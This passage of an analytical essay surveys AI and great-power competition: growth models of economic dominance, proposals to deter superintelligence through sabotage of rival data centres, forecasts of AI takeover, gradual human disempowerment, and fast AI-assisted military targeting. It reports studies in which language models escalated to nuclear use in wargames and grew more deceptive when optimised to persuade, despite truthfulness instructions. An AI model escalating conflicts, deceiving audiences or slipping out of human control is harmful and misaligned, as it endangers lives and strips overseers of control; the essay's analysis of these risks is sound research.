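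He models this with the equation Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Two countries that follow the same equation drift apart if they start at different sizes. With k = 0.01 and one country twice the size of the other, the figures are:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
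|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 25 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 98% |

The larger country's output becomes infinite in year 50 under the equation, so physical limits must slow growth at some point. Most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. For one country to account for nearly all output, output would eventually have to double every couple of years.

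If everyone else trades freely, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from the rest. The United States produces about 25 percent, so the other countries would together form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could pass the halfway mark. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he puts the United States at about 70 percent after a similar rise. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

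No country is self-sufficient, though. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places, including the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in under two years. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

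The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals can copy the leader's technology. Countries behind the frontier often grow faster than the leader because they don't have to invent anything, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American system might teach a German firm to build robots, which would then be located and taxed in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that are profitable for American companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks this would most likely happen through a bloc that extended today's chip controls.

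Davidson's critic thought copying would be too slow. If the leader's economy moved a hundred times faster than normal, German engineers working at human speed would finish copying a robot long after it was obsolete. Davidson replied that Germany would have good AI too, perhaps bought from competing American firms, and that a company like ASML could refuse a bad deal and wait six months for the second-placed lab. The critic expected the leader to get round ASML by hacking it, buying it or paying its suppliers more. In the end they disagreed mainly about how fast factories and robots could multiply. Davidson agreed that the leader would win if it got more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the software boom ending, but he doubted that capital would double every three months so soon.

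A bloc that outgrew the rest could also split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can leave the other 25 behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country reached 90 percent of world output through better technology, its share would normally shrink once others caught up. But if it had claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy by then, it would keep its share of output.

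A single company would find all this harder. In Davidson's example, a firm with a monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the firm would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had estimated that each doubling would take about a year, in which case overtaking the rest of the world would take nearly nine years. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible, because the firm's AI would by then be well beyond human level. A company would at least find it easier than a country to keep its secrets, since it would not have to stop competing firms from selling them.

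All of these calculations leave out force, as Davidson acknowledges. A leader that expected a rival to match its AI in six months could use that time to slow the rival down through sabotage or political pressure. Rivals would also resist as their share of the world economy fell toward 2 percent. They could blockade the leader or bomb its factories, and the critic's claim that even a small country could outgrow the world assumed that nobody would do so. Growth to dominance is therefore unlikely to stay peaceful, but it could still give a state the industrial base to win the conflict that followed, especially if its rivals noticed late.

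### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed turning this fear of being overtaken into a deterrent. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it build a superintelligence alone. If every state knew this, none would try to build one alone, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

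A state could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, starting with covert interference in a training run and escalating to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, and then wider hostilities. States would act before a superintelligence existed, and Hendrycks has suggested a threshold of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. To enforce it, a state would have to know how many chips its rival has, where its data centres are and what its scientists are working on. It would also have to tell whether a data centre is running automated AI research or serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on thresholds, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

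They have good reason to think such attacks would do damage today. As Hendrycks and Khoja note, frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Most labs also have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

Most critics compare the scheme with nuclear deterrence, which it resembles in name. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. The United States might also respond with force to an attack on its data centres, and China might not attack if it expected that. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, think that neither country could hit hundreds of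 AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr repeats both points in a later essay.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI, argues that sabotage would probably only cause delay. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay of some months will not deter a government that believes it is competing for control of the world. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry it out.

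Poor information can cause both false alarms and missed threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although its developers had not hidden their work particularly well.

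Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this describes the dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. Their scheme does not depend on retaliation, so the prospect of attack can deter a state even if it would not know who attacked it. Vague thresholds can also deter. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

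The reply about vagueness is weaker than the one about retaliation, because people can recognise the destruction of a power grid after it happens, whereas a state that waits to see whether a rival's research has become fully automatic may wait too long. Delaney, who has reviewed the whole dispute, thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by six months or more, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they show how a plan with three fairly likely steps can still fail most of the time.

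Another difficulty is that the plan is meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence, so it offers little guidance to two states that already have it. If only one state has it, Mazarr and his colleagues argue, that state can block the other's attack. If both have systems of about the same ability, neither is about to be dominated, so there is less reason to attack. The temptation could return whenever one of them started another burst of self-improvement. By then, though, each would have a superintelligence to defend its networks and hide its computers, so sabotage would be harder. Much of the economy might also run on the same chips, which would bring sabotage closer to all-out war.

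Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept a limit of this sort. They hope that sabotage will hold off a bid for dominance for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. What should replace sabotage is disputed. Mazarr wants states to promise not to attack each other's AI and to harden and disperse their own, so that each could always retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Both proposals work against deterrence by sabotage, which requires data centres to stay vulnerable, so a government cannot fully pursue both resilience and this kind of deterrence at once. It makes more sense to accept vulnerability early on, when a state can still prevent a recursion, and move to resilience later, when the aim is for several powers to survive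 one another.

### One dominant power or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled how many superintelligences would survive a contest between AIs that pursue power for themselves. The first AI needs time A to prepare an attack that permanently disables its rival. The second starts later, after a lag L, and needs time D to protect itself. The first wins if A is less than L + D. Because the second AI starts later, its defence may come too late even if it takes less time to prepare than the attack.

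If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 days and the defence 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 days and the defence 3 days, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent. The model applies equally well to states whose AIs obey them. Suppose the leader would need three years to build the weapons and industry for a conquest, and a laggard seven months behind would need one year to prepare its defence. The laggard would be ready after 19 months, before the leader could attack, so both would survive. A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike has already prepared part of its defence, so its preparation time, D, is close to zero for any attack that those forces would deter.

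More rivals make total victory harder, since the leader has to beat all of them. With an independent 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have a 59 percent chance of beating them all. An actor that does not know whether it is in the lead also has more reason to defend than to attack. Herd is more pessimistic about larger numbers because he counts the owners who might start a war, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count the rivals an attacker must defeat. Adding owners could make attempts at conquest more likely but less likely to succeed, which is dangerous if failed attempts also kill people.

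They prefer several superintelligences to one. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values, a single winner would probably not be aligned, while in a large population about a tenth would be on humanity's side and people could form alliances with them. They accept that long wars between AIs could reverse this judgement. If the systems are obedient, the outcome depends on whom they obey. One dominant government might be benevolent or tyrannical, and nobody could correct a bad result. With several powers, at least some would probably be tolerable, and people might be able to leave the others.

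Another forecaster also thinks a world with several powers would be safer, mostly because a bid for sole dominance requires haste and secrecy. The forecaster puts the chance that the leading project attempts such a bid at two in three, and humanity's chance of then avoiding catastrophe at one in four. If the leader aims for a world of several powers instead, that chance rises to three in four. Overall, this gives a 17 percent chance of a world with one dominant power, a 25 percent chance of a world with several, and a 58 percent chance of catastrophe, chiefly an AI takeover. The forecaster gives even odds that the outcome will be settled by the end of 2031.

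If guaranteed control over AI removed the whole risk of catastrophe and nothing else changed, the forecast would put the chance of a single dominant power at 67 percent and of several powers at 33 percent. These figures overstate the effect of control, because the risks of war and misuse would remain and the forecast counts every attempt that humanity survives as a success.

A dominant power would have the second level of human control more completely than anyone has today. Its leaders could pause for as long as they chose, and no rival could punish them for it. Other governments could pause only where the dominant power allowed it. Whether the public had any say would depend on the dominant power's own institutions, which a small group might already have captured and in which foreigners would have no vote.

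If several powers survived, none could settle the future for everyone, and people would have more than one government to appeal to. But each government would still have to consider what its rivals might do during any pause. A secure means of retaliation would help, because a state that could not be disarmed quickly would have more time to make decisions. It would help much less with slower competition in industry and research, where a government that insists on human decisions may fall behind even if no one attacks it.

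## Whether people keep making the decisions when rivals hand theirs to AI

Even if several powers survive and every AI obeys its orders, competition might leave people making few of the decisions. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

### Why institutions have needed people

*Position*, a 2025 conference paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work. A firm pays wages because it cannot run without workers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and loyal. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, that reason disappears, and competition rewards the firms and governments that stop relying on people soonest.

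An example from the online debate about the paper compares two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers. The other buys ten AI workers. If each AI worker does as much as a person, the second firm gets the work of ten people for the same money that gets the first firm the work of six. Investors prefer the second firm, it cuts its prices, and the first firm must copy it or close.

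States could face similar pressure, because money spent on citizens who no longer produce anything can't be spent on chips or weapons. The strength of that pressure depends on economic growth. One participant in the debate put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1 percent of world output. Another answered that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would take nearly all of it. But if output grew a hundredfold, maintaining today's living standards would take only about 1 percent. The temptation to neglect people would therefore be greatest after AI had replaced most workers but before it had made the world much richer.

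People might try to use the power they still have in one area to protect themselves in another. For example, voters could demand a tax on AI companies to replace lost wages. But those companies would grow richer as they replaced workers, and they could spend some of the money on lobbying and on persuading the public that the change was good. Legislators might also depend on AI to draft and explain the tax law. If the tax passed, people would rely on the state for their income at a time when the state relied on them less. If the state then stopped paying them, those who could no longer earn wages might have nothing.

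The links between these areas could also help people, who hold most of the power in all of them today. Voters who have savings and a free press are hard to ignore, even if they have no jobs. The argument that people will lose power depends on something weakening their position. The most likely cause is the loss of their economic value, because no earlier technology has made nearly all human work unnecessary.

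### A model with two teams

A defender of the paper reduced the argument to a contest between two teams, A and B. Each team consists of people and AI systems, and both begin with people in charge. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible within a week. The people in B ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to remain in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

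This result assumes that B's condition reduces B's power and that a small difference in power is fatal. A critic disputed both assumptions. In the critic's version, A and B are AI companies, and B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, while leaving its people the final say over how to use that power. Keeping the people alive takes very few resources, so B wins almost half the time.

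For the case where alignment isn't solved, the critic supposes that B spends an extra month on safety work that has an even chance of succeeding. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases. Its safety work succeeds in half of those, so its people win and keep control in one case out of six. That is much worse than one in two, but the critic attributes the drop to misaligned AI rather than to a gradual handover.

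The two sides disagreed mainly about whether keeping people in charge would reduce B's power once or keep slowing its growth. Suppose the teams start with equal power and both can survive. If B loses a tenth of its power once, it still has 47 percent of their combined power. If B's power instead grows 1 percent less each week than A's, B has 37 percent after a year and 7 percent after five years.

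Which of these is more realistic depends on what being in charge involves. If B's people choose only the long-term goals and keep the ability to change their AI's orders, the disadvantage could be small. If they insist on understanding each major decision before the AI acts, they delay every one, and the delay puts B at a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. The model's author thought that once AI could simulate a meeting in seconds, no organisation that took hours or weeks to hold a real one would last.

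The result can occur even without misaligned AI. A team might have a perfectly obedient system but not know it. Testing the system adds to the alignment tax even if it never reveals a fault, so competition favours people who trust their AI on little evidence. An obedient AI might also tell its owner that it could build a successor that would win the contest but had only a 90 percent chance of being obedient, and the owner might well agree. After seven such replacements, the chance that every successor had been obedient would be 48 percent.

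Assuming that superintelligence can be controlled removes this problem only if owners can verify control of each new generation of systems without much time or expense. Even then, waiting for people to decide remains a disadvantage. It can still push people out of everyday decisions, but it gives them much less reason to give up the power to take those decisions back.

### Everyone, or most people

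In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his reply to the paper, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence this way but doubts that everyone would. People who own capital would still receive an income after wages disappeared, and their AI could invest it for them. The leaders of the main states and AI companies, perhaps only a few dozen people, would still hold their offices. If alignment were solved, each could have a truthful superintelligent assistant to warn them if they were about to lose power.

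Davidson therefore asks why such people would compete so hard that they all lost control. They would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them negotiate. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, and then take control of whatever their own AIs had won. He guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes the post as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper.

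Kulveit answered in the comments that holding an office is different from having power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in those duties and could spend the money. Today the authority still bears his title, but he decides nothing. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution, leaving the people at the top to approve what it produces. An American AI that served the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist.

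Other commenters objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and Parliament's supporters later drove out James II. The cases also differ because members of Parliament wanted some of the king's power for themselves, while an obedient AI would not try to take any. A president who lost power over such a system would probably lose it to other people, such as the officials who wrote its instructions.

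Davidson is more convincing than Kulveit on whether anyone stays in charge, because somebody can still give orders to a controllable system. But Kulveit's reply shows that it may be hard to identify who that is. When a ministry controls the AI, perhaps no single minister has the authority to change what it is doing, and a minister who tried might need the approval of colleagues who get their advice from the same AI.

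Leaders might also keep control of their AI but, like the two generals, not dare to pause it. Davidson thinks they could reach an agreement because there would be so few of them. One of the paper's co-authors was less hopeful, because the parties must divide the gains from cooperation and there is often no obvious way to do so. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power even if they expected their AI to take over afterwards. Davidson answered that a leader with an aligned AI need not accept that bargain, since she could hand over to a system that kept representing her interests.

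Davidson also tried to build the strongest case that everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved. Companies might sell AI that flatters users because users prefer it to AI that tells them hard truths. Governments might want systems that justify whatever they are already doing. Developers might then persuade themselves that their products were honest, until nobody had an adviser that would warn them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever somebody can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. People who work at AI companies would also want honest systems for themselves.

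Whether a few leaders keep control may make little practical difference to most people. Even if every AI still obeyed its principal, most people would have lost the third level of human control, a say in what principals do. This could happen without a coup if the leaders let competition continue until they no longer needed anyone's consent.

Davidson objects to treating every handover as a loss. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and suggests that keeping them in charge of decisions an aligned AI would make better could be like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. This is persuasive when the AI serves the people the decision affects, but much less so when it obeys a principal at war with them.

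### Speed in military command

Armed forces have unusually strong reasons to hand decisions to AI, because a slow decision can get people killed. These reasons get stronger as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose an army's staff takes 60 minutes to find and identify a target, and its commander then takes five minutes to approve the strike. Removing her approval would save about 8 percent of the time. If AI cuts the staff's work to one minute, removing it would save about 83 percent.

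Whether a commander has time to approve a strike depends on how fast the enemy can move. If a missile launcher needs ten minutes to pack up and leave after firing, a six-minute process will catch it, and a faster one gains nothing. But if the enemy's AI gets the launcher moving in three minutes, the time she takes to approve the strike lets it escape. A rival that speeds up can therefore leave her less time to think.

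The best-known system of this kind is the American military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines data from many sources, and commanders can use it to list targets and rank them by importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that with Maven, 20 people in an American corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

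*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. The total reached 13,000 over 38 days, according to an official cited by Breaking Defense, which averages about 340 a day. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that a system that shortens the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). Karp sells the system, and a campaign against a much weaker air force is not a good test of how it would perform against an equal.

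Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the war that people always make the final decision on whether to strike. He also said that AI helps leaders decide faster than the enemy can react, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Both statements can be true, but one way to decide faster is to consider less. The British defence think tank RUSI warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that armed forces may trade careful thought for speed without noticing, as the tools become routine.

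### What a human approval is worth

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers were on duty at all times and divided the targets between them, one officer could spend about 14 minutes on each. If the number of targets rose tenfold with the same number of officers, that would fall to 86 seconds. These figures probably understate the time available for targets struck on the first day in Iran, because planners usually choose many of a war's opening targets in advance.

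An approval can also lose its meaning when somebody has already made the real choice. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to review the targets it proposed. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people still made the important decision, but they made it once for a whole class of targets, and the officer reviewing each case applied their rule.

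How much an officer adds depends on how good the system is. In American military tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time as of 2024, while human analysts managed about 84 percent, according to Tech Brew. An attentive officer could correct many of the mistakes such a system makes.

An officer could correct far fewer of a superintelligence's mistakes. Suppose that an AI is right about 99 percent of yes-or-no questions, an officer is right about 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 11 percent of questions, and the AI will be right in eleven out of twelve of those disagreements. If the officer overrules the AI every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 99 percent to 90 percent, so after a while a sensible officer stops overruling it. This reasoning applies only to questions of fact, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. But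 an officer who has stopped questioning the AI about facts may also stop asking whether destroying the tank is worth the risk of a wider war.

Experiments on how people respond to AI advice have had more mixed results. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had attended university. Each participant saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and had to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation said to come from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

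The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests they were paying attention to its reliability. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may help people use AI sensibly.

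Skill may explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time. The civilians were right 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Experts under time pressure also follow bad advice sometimes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. Half of the images had a time limit. The advice improved their results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

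The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger, and the pathologists relied more on the AI. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. Some other studies have also found that people rely more on automation when hurried, while others have found that they rely on it less.

In both experiments, most people did not simply accept the AI's answer, which counts against the view that human approval is always a formality. But both experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. A commander given a list of a thousand recommended targets has usually formed no opinion about any of them, so her errors would mostly be failures to notice the AI's mistakes, which neither experiment measured. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy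 varies, so better AI could make people worse at catching its rare mistakes.

Overruling a machine can be disastrous too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer. Requiring human approval protects people only if the person approving has the time, information and skill to improve on the machine's answer.

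### How obedient systems could escalate a war

Two AI systems can follow their orders exactly and still turn a small clash into a large one. Suppose two states each order their AI to answer any attack with one 20 percent stronger. After six responses, the attacks are about three times as strong as the first. The leaders have six days to stop the escalation if each response takes a day, but only an hour if each takes ten minutes, and they may spend most of that hour finding out what has happened.

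Either state could limit how forcefully its AI responds. But a rival that learned the limit would know when it could escalate further without facing a harsher response. A government might therefore keep the limit secret or set it high, and either choice makes a runaway exchange more dangerous.

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

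The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level:

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

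Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the change. Even so, GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games without a deadline and became very aggressive when it was about to lose and had little time left, so testing it only without deadlines would have given the wrong idea of how it behaved.

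Payne also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The opponent saw the action but didn't know it was accidental. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents that escalated an already extreme choice, while Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, and its results look far less escalatory. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with versions that vary the wording and the country the model is advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Between 8 and 22 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat, depending on the model.

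The two sets of results are closer than they look, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 26 percent chance of using them at least once in 15 decisions. Payne's rates are still much higher, probably partly because his models faced an opponent who kept escalating, whereas each question in the benchmark stood alone.

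The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who got different answers to the same question would have reason to distrust all of them. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

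Neither experiment reproduces a real command. A general has staff, lawyers and allies, and she can ask for more information or send a private message to the other side. The benchmark offered only fixed options. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the options in a small follow-up, the models did so for 19 percent of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. Payne's models may have behaved as they did because their game had to have a winner. Neither experiment had human players for comparison, but Payne notes that models were more aggressive than national security experts in an earlier simulation of a crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also compares models with humans, using simulations originally designed to train people.

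Neither experiment studied what happens when a person receives the model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. AI could still influence those decisions by choosing which options a leader sees. If nuclear threats kept appearing among those options, leaders might come to see them as ordinary.

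A government that could control its AI could forbid it to recommend nuclear threats, so the tendencies of today's models would matter less. They would still matter wherever the government's orders left the choice to the AI. A government can't write orders for every crisis in advance, and the faster a war moves, the more of it the AI will fight before anyone can write new orders.

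## Whether long competition favours values that people would reject

Over decades or centuries, competition could also change which values the most powerful actors hold. Joe Carlsmith observed in a 2025 talk that power wins competitions, and that power is different from goodness. If actors become slightly more likely to win by giving up good things, then leisure, beauty and concern for the weak may gradually disappear, much as a hard-pressed firm cuts holidays to the minimum that keeps its staff productive. Carlsmith also discussed the problem in Forethought's interview *consciousness and competition*, which describes him as working at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude.

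### Useless as workers, but still setting the aims

Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard does the work and the parents' love directs it. The children benefit even though they contribute nothing to their own defence.

Today these roles often overlap, because most people work to support themselves and their families, but AI could separate them. Carlsmith expects human workers to become uncompetitive at almost every job in the long run, but that would not make human values uncompetitive. A state's AI systems could do all its manufacturing and fighting on orders that reflect what its citizens want, even if no citizen could do either job as well. The citizens would still need a way to make the government listen to them once it no longer needed their work.

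The arrangement also depends on AI that follows orders, and careful developers face an alignment tax, meaning the competitive disadvantage of making AI obedient. Carlsmith points out that an actor's values can also put it at a disadvantage. A state that refuses to bomb hospitals gives up some military options however well its AI obeys. That disadvantage would remain even if controllable superintelligence removed the alignment tax.

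### Contests that everyone would like to stop

Some competition is negative-sum and, as in the prisoner's dilemma, leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. Suppose two evenly matched states race to seize 100 units of land, and the race ruins 40 percent of what each wins. Each wins 50 units, but only 30 are usable. If they split the land equally without racing, each would have 50 usable units.

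Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about contests like this. Nobody wants the waste, so an agreement can make everyone better off, and advanced technology may make agreements easier to reach and keep. He thinks people who worry about races to the bottom often don't distinguish this problem from a harder one, in which some values put their holders at a disadvantage even when competition wastes nothing.

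### The strategy-stealing assumption

The harder problem arises if an assumption that the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is false. Christiano considers an AI whose aims people do not share. He assumes that for any strategy this AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and positions they can later use for whatever they want. For example, a state that wants parks and a rival that wants monuments could build the same factories and armies for 50 years, and differ only in what they did with them afterwards.

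The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

If the assumption holds, good values should keep roughly the share of influence they start with. Suppose the unwelcome AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people divide the rest equally among 99 groups. If each group competes as well as the AI does, each should end up with about 1 percent. This argument, from the researcher Jessica Taylor, requires a zero-sum contest, in which one side gains only what others lose. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, gives reasons why real contests are different.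 An actor can threaten to destroy something that everyone values, and a small group can leave larger groups to spend the resources needed to prevent a catastrophe.

Wei Dai objected that an AI which respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that a rival AI without that restriction could plan for the long term and exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that instead of giving a narrow order, such as to start a car company, the user could tell the AI to gather flexible influence and keep that influence under the user's control. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow idea of the user's wishes to argue that the AI would be safe, and a broad one to argue that it could compete.

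Christiano's reply is persuasive about strategy for a government with a controllable superintelligence. A minister can order the AI to secure the country's position for the next century, and it will plan as well as any rival's AI. But the broader the order, the less the minister is likely to understand about how the AI carries it out.

### Where rival states could not copy each other

Carlsmith's clearest case of failure is a rival that values growth for its own sake. He calls such actors "locusts", a word he came to dislike because it treats them as pests. Suppose one of the two states competing for land wants it for people to live on, while the other only wants to expand its industry as fast as possible and finds ruined land just as useful. Racing is worth 50 units to the second state, so it gains nothing from an equal division. If its willingness to ruin land also lets it win 80 of the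 100 units, it will reject any offer below 80. The first state would win 20 units by racing, of which only 12 would be usable, so it might have to settle for 15.

In the talk, Carlsmith said nobody could make a deal with such a rival to prevent the waste, but in the interview he said only that its opponents would be in a weak bargaining position. The example supports the milder claim, as long as the rival only tolerates waste. If it enjoyed the race itself, it might not accept any offer. No present government values growth alone, and Carlsmith admits it is a little unfair to pick whichever rival would do best against good values. He still expects some pressure towards values like that rival's, because an actor that comes to value power for its own sake may compete better than one that wants it for something else.

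Refusing to use immoral methods is a more familiar disadvantage. One government might refuse to flood a rival's election with invented scandals, while the rival is willing to do this to it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a similar problem by optimising language models to win over simulated audiences. In elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. In marketing, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and on social media, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

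The models became more deceptive even when they were instructed to stay truthful. A controllable system would follow that instruction, but its owner would then have to either lose some votes or order it to lie. The experiment doesn't show how many votes the owner would lose, because an honest campaign might find other ways to win, and real voters can learn to distrust a liar.

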